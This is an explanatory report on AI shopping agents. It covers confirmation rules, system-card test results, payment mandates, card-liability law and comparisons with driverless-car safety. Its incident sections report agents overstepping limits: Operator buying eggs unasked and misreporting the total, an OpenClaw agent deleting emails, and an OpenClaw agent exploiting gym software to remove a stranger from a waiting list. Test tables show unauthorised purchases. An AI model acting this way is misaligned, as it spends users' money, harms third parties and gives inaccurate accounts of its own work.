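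Even a small audit of software could expose a very large exaggeration. If an app automates 90% of its purchases, the chance that ten randomly chosen purchases were all made by hand is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so an auditor who found this could safely reject the claim. Confirming a high rate takes a larger sample. If the auditor checks 300 random purchases and finds no human involvement, then by the rule from the shopkeeper's example, the share with human involvement is below about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

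The auditor must choose which purchases to check from a complete list, after the purchases have been made. A demonstration arranged in advance proves very little, since the company can pick a shop where the software works or have a worker ready to help. The logs must also show whether software or a person made each click, because the retailer's records may not.

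## Purchases and payments: confirmation rules, incident reports and who bears the loss

People who let an agent shop for them need to know when they can stop a wrong purchase, and who pays if they don't.

### From instruction to settlement

A card purchase passes through several stages, and the user's options change at each one.

| Stage | What happens | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user describes the product | Set a price limit or name the permitted shops |
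| Login | The agent enters the user's account at a shop | Remove any saved card first |
| Choice | The agent compares products and fills the basket | Look at the basket |
| Checkout | The shop adds delivery, tax and tips | Confirm or refuse the total |
| Authorisation | The card issuer approves the payment and reserves the money | Authenticate, or rely on a limit set with the issuer |
| Before dispatch | The shop prepares the order | Cancel |
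| Settlement | The money reaches the shop's bank, often a day or more later | Ask for a refund or dispute the charge |

Checkout is the best place to ask for confirmation, because the full price often isn't visible until then. OpenAI instructed its browser agent, Operator, to ask before submitting a purchase but not before adding items to a cart, according to the prompt Willison reproduced in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*.

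Most of these checks depend on the agent. If it misreads the total or fails to ask for confirmation, the first safeguard that still works is the card issuer's spending limit, because the issuer sees the amount the shop actually charges.

### How often agents ask before they buy

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early test in which the agent was given 100 everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing email, initially without its safeguards. It made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Eight would have taken a few minutes to undo. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person, the wrong item in a food delivery and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The Wilson interval for those five is about 2% to 11% of tasks.

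OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation, then tested it on 607 tasks. Operator asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation, a measure known as confirmation recall. OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

Those two percentages are consistent only if users catch nearly every mistake they're asked about. If all mistakes count equally, the reduction in risk is the recall multiplied by the user's catch rate, so a 90% reduction implies a catch rate of 98%. Anthropic's paid testers had a catch rate of 13.6%, which would reduce risk by 12.5%. Shoppers may do much better than that, but the 90% still looks like an estimate that assumes very attentive users.

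Recall also takes no account of unnecessary questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

OpenAI repeated the test on two later products. It reported the result for a version of Operator based on its o3 model in May (OpenAI, 2025) and the result for ChatGPT agent in July (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

| Product | Recall when first published | Recall in the July card | Financial transactions |
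|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, based on GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% | – |
| Operator, based on o3 | 94% | 92.1% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% | 100% |

The July figures for the two Operators are lower than the original ones, so the test or its scoring seems to have changed. The drop is about as large as the gaps between products, so it is impossible to tell which product asked most reliably. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors.

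The 100% for financial transactions is more reassuring, but the cards don't give the number of transactions tested. If there were 50, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of the high-stakes financial tasks it was supposed to refuse, such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures what the agent did as well as whether it asked first. OpenAI put its models in realistic workplace software and counted unauthorised transactions with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to get the user's approval.

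| Model | Without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 37% |

The policy, which is on by default for users, greatly reduced unauthorised transactions by the older models. It had a smaller effect on Astra, which made far fewer even without it. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, using ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, so 4.3% isn't the chance that an ordinary purchase goes wrong. But even the best model sometimes spent money without permission, although every task had a safe way to finish.

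In late September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and can work while the user is away. Permissions are harder to track over such long periods. In one test, OpenAI changed the task or the permissions partway through, and dots responded properly in 45 of 49 cases. These included all 17 cases in which the permission explicitly changed, but a sample that small is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 16%.

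In another test, dots worked through a chain of related tasks with different permissions. They overstepped moderately in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of samples with ten. A shopping agent could make a similar mistake by treating a user's permission for one purchase on Monday as permission for another on Friday.

### Rules at Anthropic, Google and Amazon

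Anthropic, Google and Amazon have similar rules but don't appear to publish a comparable recall figure. When Anthropic introduced its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025, it said Claude would ask before high-risk actions such as purchases. It also blocked the extension from some kinds of website, including financial services.

Google leaves more to developers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*, the model proposes the next action, which the developer's program can carry out or hold. The model marks some actions as needing confirmation, according to Google's developer documentation, but the developer has to build the prompt that the user sees. Google designed the "auto browse" feature in its own browser, Chrome, to pause before a purchase.

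Amazon lets users approve a purchase just before it is made or well in advance. Buy for Me orders from other companies' websites after the user confirms the order details. Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, can buy a product automatically when its price falls to a level the user chose, so the user may have given permission weeks earlier.

Products also differ in what happens if the user doesn't reply. According to the AI Agent Index's entry on *ChatGPT Agent*, checkout is among the tasks that need the user's input, but the agent can sometimes continue without an answer when it asks for feedback. That may be fine for a minor choice, such as a font, but at checkout the agent has to treat silence as a refusal.

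### A vendor's survey of 45 tools

Kazlauskas (2026), in *Agentic Capability Report*, scored 45 AI browsing tools for Decodo, a company that sells web-data services. The report found that only two, Amazon's Nova Act and OpenAI's ChatGPT Desktop, can both complete a purchase and pause to check with the user.

Decodo's survey is based mostly on documentation. A tool got two points for a capability its vendor clearly described, one for a partial or implied claim, and none if the vendor didn't mention it. Decodo then lowered some scores after its own tests. None of the five tools listed as losing points was among the six with full marks for purchases, so the headline seems to be based mainly on what the vendors wrote.

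The product documents don't support the survey's headline count very well. Nova Act is a toolkit for developers, who have to add the human approval step to their own programs, so it doesn't necessarily pause for a shopper. Claude for Chrome scored 18 out of 20. It lost one point for session memory and must have lost the other for purchases, because it wasn't among the six tools with full marks there. Yet the survey also reports that Claude's purchases wait for the user, which suggests Claude can make them. One more point for Claude would have raised the count from two tools to three.

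The survey also leaves Gemini in Chrome off its list of tools with a documented pause, even though Google describes one for auto browse. It says ten tools document a pause but names only nine, and its table of 45 tools has only 44 rows. Two of those rows, "Gemini in Chrome" and "Chrome Gemini", have the same score and may be the same product.

The most useful result is probably that 18 of the 35 tools with fully documented multi-step tasks had no documented confirmation step. Some of those tools may require confirmation anyway, but buyers can't count on a step that the vendor hasn't documented.

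### What went wrong in four incidents

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes how a columnist asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to grocery services where he had saved his credit cards, then walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, he learned from a phone alert that Operator had bought eggs from Instacart for $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, fees and a tip made up the rest.

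The buyer had authorised Operator to search and, at one shop, to add more eggs to see the final price. Operator should have asked him to confirm the purchase but did not. The loss was small, and he received the eggs. The case is well documented because he described it in detail and OpenAI acknowledged the mistake.

Operator also reported the total as $19.68. If it had asked for approval using that figure, the columnist might have agreed to a purchase that cost 60% more. A confirmation prompt should take the price directly from the shop, not from the agent's summary. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a built-in checkout for Instacart orders in ChatGPT, which presumably makes such misreadings less likely.

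The OpenClaw agent that deleted more than 200 emails also had an instruction to ask first. Its user wrote on X that she had told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. She said her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the earlier conversation to make room, and it lost her instruction. She lost no money. Her screenshots support her account, though a full log would be better evidence of the cause.

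In both cases, the requirement to ask was a text instruction that the model had to keep following. A permission prompt built into the program, or a bank that requires the user's approval, still works if the model loses track of its instructions.

The $30,000 booking that an agent reportedly made in Davos involved a much larger sum, but the user didn't necessarily lose that amount. If the user could cancel for free, they might have lost only time. If they asked for a booking without setting a limit, it's also unclear whether any check failed. Without the original instruction, the cancellation terms and proof of payment, the case shows only that an agent can commit its user to a large sum.

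People other than the user can also bear the loss. The Indian Express reports that an Australian man asked an OpenClaw agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited flaws in the gym's software, booked classes weeks before reservations opened and removed someone ahead of him from the list, who had no chance to approve the change. The user had authorised the goal but not those methods, and nothing made the agent check them with him. The story comes from the user, so it is less well documented than the egg case.

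### Why incidents don't give a rate

Public reports can't show how often agents make unapproved purchases, because neither the total number of purchases by agents nor the share of unapproved ones that people report is public. Suppose there are ten reported cases and agents have made a million purchases. The rate is one in 100,000 if people reported every case, but if they reported only 1%, there were 1,000 cases and the rate is one in 1,000.

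The reported cases aren't a random sample, either. A columnist who tests an agent for an article will write about it buying $31 eggs, while most people would complain to the shop or do nothing. The same event can also be reported several times. AARP retold the egg story in its guide to agents, but the AI Incident Database correctly treats it as a single incident, *Incident 1028*.

### Permission given in advance

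A user can't confirm a purchase an agent makes while they're asleep, but they can set conditions beforehand. Recent payment schemes let shops and banks check some of those conditions themselves.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records permission in "mandates" that the user signs cryptographically. The signature lets others verify who approved the mandate and that nobody has altered it since. As Google first described the protocol, there were two ways to authorise a purchase:

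- **With the buyer present**, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs the contents and price. The user then checks and signs the same details, which creates a Cart Mandate.
- **Without the buyer present**, the user signs an Intent Mandate in advance. It describes what the agent may buy and can include a price limit and an expiry date. The agent can complete the purchase later if it meets those conditions.

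In both cases, a separate Payment Mandate tells the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

How well a mandate protects the buyer depends on its conditions. A $20 limit on the final total would have blocked the $31.43 order, because a computer can compare the two amounts. A condition such as "the cheapest eggs" would not have blocked it, since neither Instacart nor the bank knows what every other shop charges. The limit also has to include delivery and tips, because a $20 limit on the eggs alone would have let the purchase through.

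Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token that a particular agent can use. The user can set spending limits and withdraw the agent's access without replacing the card. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol gives the seller a token that works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time.

Users need a limit on total spending as well as on each purchase. With a limit of $50 per purchase and no monthly limit, an agent stuck in a loop could place 20 orders and spend $1,000. The earlier break-even calculation gives a rough limit for each purchase, since asking the user about a smaller purchase costs more than it saves.

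If an agent makes 40 purchases under one mandate, the log may show one approval for the mandate and none for the purchases, as with commands that users allow in advance.

### Does a mistaken purchase count as unauthorised?

US law limits how much a cardholder can lose if a thief uses their card. Whether the same protection covers an agent's mistake depends largely on how the law defines "unauthorised", which differs for debit and credit cards.

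Regulation E is the federal rule for debit cards and bank transfers. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or login to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if a person with authority to make transfers exceeds that authority.

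The limits on what a consumer owes after losing a debit card apply only to unauthorised transfers. A consumer who reports the loss within two business days owes at most $50. Someone who reports it later can owe up to $500, or more if they leave unauthorised transfers on a statement unreported for over 60 days.

If the columnist had paid for his eggs by debit card, his bank could have argued that he made the transfer himself using software, because an AI agent isn't a "person" under Regulation E, which defines the term as a human being or an organisation. If OpenAI counted as the person who made the transfer, the bank could have said that he gave OpenAI access by logging Operator in. The bank would probably also have said that he benefited from the transfer because he received the eggs.

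His best reply would be that he had authorised a search and no payments, whereas the commentary's example is someone who had permission to make transfers and exceeded it. But the exclusion depends on whether he handed over access, and includes nothing about the purpose of that access. The bank seems to have the stronger case, though not an overwhelming one.

Credit cards have a lower liability limit, $50, but the Truth in Lending Act defines unauthorised use more narrowly. Use is unauthorised only if the buyer had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority exists if the cardholder's own conduct gave the seller good reason to think the buyer had permission.

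The federal appeals case *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991) shows how this can work against the cardholder. A company let a pilot use its fuel card for some flights but not others, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for flights it had not approved. The court held the company liable because it had given him the card and the sellers could not have known about the restriction. A shop that receives an order from a logged-in account with a saved card knows even less about what the user told the agent.

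Credit card users can also dispute a charge if the goods never arrived or weren't as agreed. This doesn't help if the agent ordered the wrong shoes and the shop filled the order correctly.

The user has a better argument when the payment resulted from fraud. In 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that if a fraudster tricks someone into sharing their account details, any transfers the fraudster makes with them are unauthorised. A payment caused by prompt injection is similar in that a criminal is behind it, but the criminal manipulates the agent that has the login and never receives the login itself.

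Under current US rules, a mistaken purchase by an agent that the user had allowed to buy things probably counts as authorised. The egg purchase is less clear, because the user had asked only for a search. No court seems to have settled either question in a case about a consumer's AI agent. Many card issuers promise customers "zero liability", but that promise usually covers only unauthorised use, so it still depends on whether the purchase was authorised.

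### Payment authentication in the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss in some cases, and all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, which could include carelessly sharing login details.

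The directive also generally requires strong authentication for online payments, such as a fingerprint and a registered phone, linked to a specific amount and payee. As long as the agent can't approve the payment too, this gives the user a confirmation prompt that doesn't depend on the agent, which would probably have prevented the egg purchase.

It is less useful when the agent chooses the wrong product. A user who approves a €90 payment to a shoe shop has authorised it, even if the agent picked the wrong size.

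When the buyer isn't present, the bank may apply an exemption, for example for some payments of up to €30. The user can also authenticate once and let the shop collect later payments. The user has eight weeks to ask the bank to refund an authorised payment if they didn't agree to an exact amount and the shop collected more than they could reasonably have expected. A high spending limit could weaken that claim, because someone who allowed up to €500 will find it hard to argue that €400 was unexpected.

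If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the payer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. But a payment can be authorised without strong authentication, so the payer may still have to argue that they never consented. The bank can't prove consent just by showing that somebody used the card.

EU consumers can also return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they can undo many mistaken purchases regardless of who authorised them. This right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or hotel rooms for fixed dates, both of which people might well ask an agent to buy.

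### Who else could pay

If the payment was authorised, the user bears the loss unless the shop or the developer agrees to a refund. If it wasn't, the bank usually refunds the user and can often recover the money from the shop. The developer doesn't automatically pay in either case, although it is best able to prevent the agent from repeating the mistake.

That is a good reason to make developers cover some of these losses. Treating every mistake as unauthorised would be a poor way to do it, because the cost would often fall on a shop that had delivered what the agent ordered. It would also encourage false claims from people who regretted a purchase.

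Signed mandates could settle some of these disputes. If the columnist had signed a $20 limit, that would be strong evidence that he hadn't agreed to the $31.43 charge, and the bank could ask who had failed to check the limit. But if the agent had spent $19 on eggs that another shop would have delivered for $12, the mandate would support the shop's case. The user's complaint would then be with the developer, whose terms of service may make users responsible for checking what the agent does.

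## What a failure costs on the road and in an account

An agent's mistaken purchase usually costs someone money. A driving mistake can kill someone, so cars need to be more reliable than most shopping agents. But some financial mistakes are closer in severity to a crash than to an unwanted grocery order.

| | Driving | A $40 purchase | Large transfers and automated trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | From a scratch to several deaths | Usually the price and some time | Anything up to a working limit |
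| Can anyone undo it? | Repairs can fix a car, but nothing reverses a death | Often, by cancelling or returning | Only if the recipient agrees, or by trading again at a new price |
| Time to intervene | Often a second or less | Hours or days | Seconds or minutes |
| Who is harmed | Passengers and anyone nearby | Mostly the buyer | The account holder and sometimes other traders |
| Is stopping safe? | Depends on where the car stops | Yes, before payment | Not if it leaves a job half done |
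| How far one fault can repeat | Every car with the same software | Every user of the same agent | Millions of orders from one program |

### How often driverless cars crash

The best independent evidence on driverless cars is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund. It reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Both figures cover only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

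That restriction took a lot of work. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. They removed duplicates, crashes away from public roads and crashes with the automation switched off, which left 736. For each one, they then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a crash that set off an airbag, but not one where somebody complained of pain and left the scene.

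Only 159 crashes passed this test, and 64 of them involved a Waymo with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Poisson method used for the disengagement counts gives a range of 0.99 to 1.63 for Waymo's rate, so the true reduction relative to human drivers could plausibly be from 60% to 76%.

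The researchers' judgement calls add uncertainty that this range doesn't include. But mistakes in those calls could explain the whole gap only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 driverless Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they accepted. The comparison may also understate Waymo's advantage, because the human rate includes only reported crashes, and many drivers keep quiet to protect their insurance premiums.

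The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the announcement, applies its results only to the driverless vehicles it covered. It gives no rate for Cruise, which had 50 of the 159 crashes, because only Waymo had disclosed its driverless mileage. It also describes its method as "unsustainable" as fleets grow, since somebody has to read every crash description.

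The study counts the crashes a vehicle was involved in, whoever caused them. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count of fatal crashes could include this death even if the Waymo was not at fault.

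Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer, which implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing only for chance. Waymo publishes its data, and journals have reviewed its method, but its human benchmark excludes freeways and doesn't adjust for the time of day.

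### Time to act, and whether stopping helps

In January 2026, a child ran from behind a parked SUV into the path of a driverless Waymo near a school in Santa Monica. The car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child, who had minor injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Losing that much speed takes about one second even at the rate California counts as hard braking, and a remote assistant couldn't have read a question in that time. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, but that estimate comes from its own model.

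Someone whose agent orders the wrong shoes may have days to cancel the order or return them. Other software actions, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database in nine seconds, leave as little time to intervene as a crash does.

A shopping agent that hasn't paid yet can almost always stop safely, and the worst likely result is that the product sells out. A stopped car can itself be a hazard. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* describes groups of Waymo cars sitting motionless at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. But carrying on can be worse. In April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed down for a flooded road and then drove into the water.

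### One fault in thousands of cars

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars over the flooding problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. If one Waymo misjudges a flood, the rest of the fleet will probably make the same mistake, whereas we can infer little about other human drivers from one driver's error.

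Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo owned every affected car, so it could tighten the restrictions on driving in bad weather across the whole fleet on the day of the incident, although it was still working on a full remedy in May.

A defect shared by every car causes a failure only when a car encounters the conditions that trigger it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall of nearly 3,900 cars after 13 incidents in April and May 2026. The other cars with the same software presumably hadn't encountered a construction zone that triggered the defect.

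Shopping agents can meet the same conditions much more widely. If a large shop redesigns its checkout page and an agent starts misreading the quantity, every user who orders there that day may get the wrong number of items. The average error rate can hide this. Suppose an agent places a million orders a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong over the long run. It might make 1,000 mistakes every day, or it might make none for 999 days and a million on the next, in which case it would look perfect in almost any test.

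### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes. An ordinary trading program made the trades, with no AI agent involved. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the customer had received all their shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

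In July 2012, Knight began installing new code that reused the setting once used to switch on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Knight installed the code in stages over several days, normally a good precaution, but the fault stayed hidden until orders with the reused setting arrived on 1 August. The missed server then kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Altogether, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

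From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw that the firm was building up unwanted shares but couldn't quickly find out why. In one attempt to fix this, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too. A log of human interventions would include this step, even though it made the losses worse.

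An automatic limit would have worked much better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, Knight held a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and owed a net $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Together, these positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit almost immediately, before any person could have reacted.

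Stopping the program didn't end the loss, because Knight still had the unwanted positions. Its trading had also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of the trades while the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got a worse price than they otherwise would have and others got a better one.

The SEC says Knight could have compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. A shopping agent's developer could similarly run a separate program that counts purchases and stops the agent if it makes more than the user requested.

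### A death and a $40 order

To compare losses on the road with losses in an account, we need a monetary value for preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million in 2025 terms, up from $9.1 million for 2012. This figure values small reductions in risk for many people, not the life of a particular person. If a safer junction reduces each of 100,000 people's chance of death by one in 100,000, it prevents one death on average and is worth $142 per person.

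Suppose each fatal crash kills one person, and each failed order loses $40 that the buyer can't recover. The expected losses are equal when

P(fatal crash) × $14,200,000 = P(lost order) × $40.

Dividing $14,200,000 by $40 gives 355,000, so a fatal crash has to be 355,000 times rarer than a lost order.

No public figure shows how often agents lose an order for good. Payment fraud statistics don't help, because a mistaken purchase by an agent probably counts as authorised and so isn't included. If we assume one lost order in 1,000, the expected loss is 4 cents per order. A robotaxi ride would have the same expected loss if there were one death in 355 million rides. Waymo's weekly totals work out to about ten miles per ride, including miles with no passenger, so that rate equals one death in 3.55 billion miles.

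The rate for orders is easier to confirm than the rate for cars. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 orders without an unrecoverable loss would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 fail this way. Confirming the matching rate for cars would take 10.65 billion miles without a death. Waymo would need about 51 years to drive that far at four million miles a week, and its software would change many times before then.

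### What the calculation leaves out

Deaths are only part of the harm from crashes. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, or 6.7 per million ten-mile rides. If such a crash cost $40,000 on average, which is only an assumption, injuries would add 27 cents to the expected loss per ride. That is nearly seven times the 4-cent expected loss per order, before counting deaths.

But most people who take a robotaxi would otherwise have travelled some other way. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. On the same assumption, crashes at that rate cost about $1.51 per ride, so a passenger who switches from an ordinary car to a Waymo may reduce total harm. To judge a shopping agent the same way, we would need to know how often people order the wrong thing themselves.

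The calculation also leaves out whether the person harmed agreed to the risk. The child in Santa Monica hadn't ordered a car or accepted any terms of service, whereas a buyer who gives an agent a card has at least chosen to use it and can set a low limit. That is a good reason to accept a higher expected loss for willing users than for passers-by, though it doesn't excuse a badly made agent. Some software agents also harm people who never chose to use them, as when one removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class.

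Refunds also change the ratio. If shops refund nine in ten wrong orders, and each refund takes $10 worth of the buyer's time, the average loss falls from $40 to $13. A fatal crash then has to be about 1.1 million times rarer than a wrong order. This assumes that buyers notice every wrong order and ask for their money back.

Very large losses have the opposite effect. Knight's loss equals 11.5 million lost $40 orders. If a loss that size occurred once in every 11.5 billion purchases, it would double the expected loss per purchase from 4 cents to 8 cents. A developer with records of a billion purchases would have about a 92% chance of never having seen one, and would then estimate the expected loss at 4 cents, half the true figure.

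In an average, one loss of $460 million also counts the same as millions of small losses that add up to that amount. Most people can absorb a $40 loss, but a company that loses hundreds of millions in a morning may be unable to pay its customers. After its loss, Knight had trouble meeting its capital requirements.

### Are cheap errors a reason to release agents earlier?

One argument is that developers can release software agents when they are less reliable than cars, because most of an agent's errors do little harm and can be undone. Waiting for an agent to be as safe as a car would deprive people of a useful product to prevent errors that take a minute to fix. This argument is quite convincing for an agent that edits files under version control or fills a shopping basket.

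The argument is much weaker for agents in general, because a small share of actions can cause nearly all of the loss. Suppose 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's estimate, and an agent gets 1% of each kind wrong. If a reversible error costs $1 and an irreversible one $5,000, the expected loss over 1,000 actions is about $10 from the 992 reversible actions and $400 from the other eight. Halving the error rate on reversible actions would save about $5, while halving it on irreversible ones would save $200.

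The opposing argument is that errors that each cost little can add up, because people notice them late and software can repeat them for every user. Suppose a million people each place one order a week, and a fault overcharges 5% of the orders by $2. Users lose $100,000 a week, so the total is about $14,000 if the developer finds the fault in a day and $2.6 million if it takes six months. The longer delay is more likely when each error is small, because few people will complain about $2.

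Refunds don't help much with errors that nobody notices. These errors can still be easier to correct than the harm from a car crash, because the developer might be able to find the affected orders in its logs and repay everyone. But the developer can't recall an email containing customers' medical records.

Both arguments are right about some actions:

| Action | When people are likely to notice an error | Can they undo it? | Is lower reliability acceptable? |
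|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code under version control | At the next test or review | Yes, before release | Usually |
| Adding a product to a basket | At checkout | Yes | Yes |
| Buying a returnable $40 product | On delivery | Mostly, with some effort | Yes, with a spending limit |
| Changing every price in a shop | Perhaps weeks later | The prices, but not always the sales | Only after checking a sample |
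| Sending money to a new payee | When the right payee complains | Only sometimes | No |
| Emailing confidential records | Perhaps never | No | No |

A developer can require different levels of reliability for different tasks. It could let the agent fill baskets now but keep it from sending money until it makes fewer mistakes. Waymo did something similar when it temporarily restricted its cars from freeways but kept them running on other roads. The program would have to enforce the agent's restriction, since an agent with a browser might reach the bank's website anyway.

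### One intervention per thousand

The same intervention rate can be acceptable for one of these actions and reckless for another. Suppose an agent needs one intervention per thousand purchases and a car needs one per thousand miles. In four million purchases or four million miles, each needs 4,000 interventions. If 1% of them come too late, 40 errors take effect:

| What goes wrong | Result of 40 errors |
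|---|---|
| A wrong order that takes $10 of the buyer's time to return | $400 lost |
| A $40 order with no refund | $1,600 lost |
| A $30,000 transfer that nobody can recover | $1.2 million lost |
| A crash with an injury | 40 injury crashes, compared with about 15 for human drivers |

For the returnable orders, supervision costs more than it saves. A ten-second check would cost 8.3 cents per order, while the expected loss if nobody intervened would be 1 cent per order.

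The $30,000 transfers need a different arrangement even though the rate is the same. The 40 late interventions cost an average of 30 cents per transfer, and a repeated fault could cost much more. A bank can prevent these losses by holding each transfer until the account owner confirms it, though this delays the transfer and works only if the owner checks the amount and the payee.

The main problem for the car is that someone has to be ready all the time. At ten miles per ride, one intervention per thousand miles is one in every hundred rides, and nobody can predict which ride it will be. If the driver has only a second to react, the company needs a person at the wheel on all hundred. Nuro's cars averaged one disengagement every 646 miles in the last California filings. That may be tolerable with a trained test driver on board, but if many of those takeovers were needed to prevent a crash,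 the car would be far too dangerous to send out without one.
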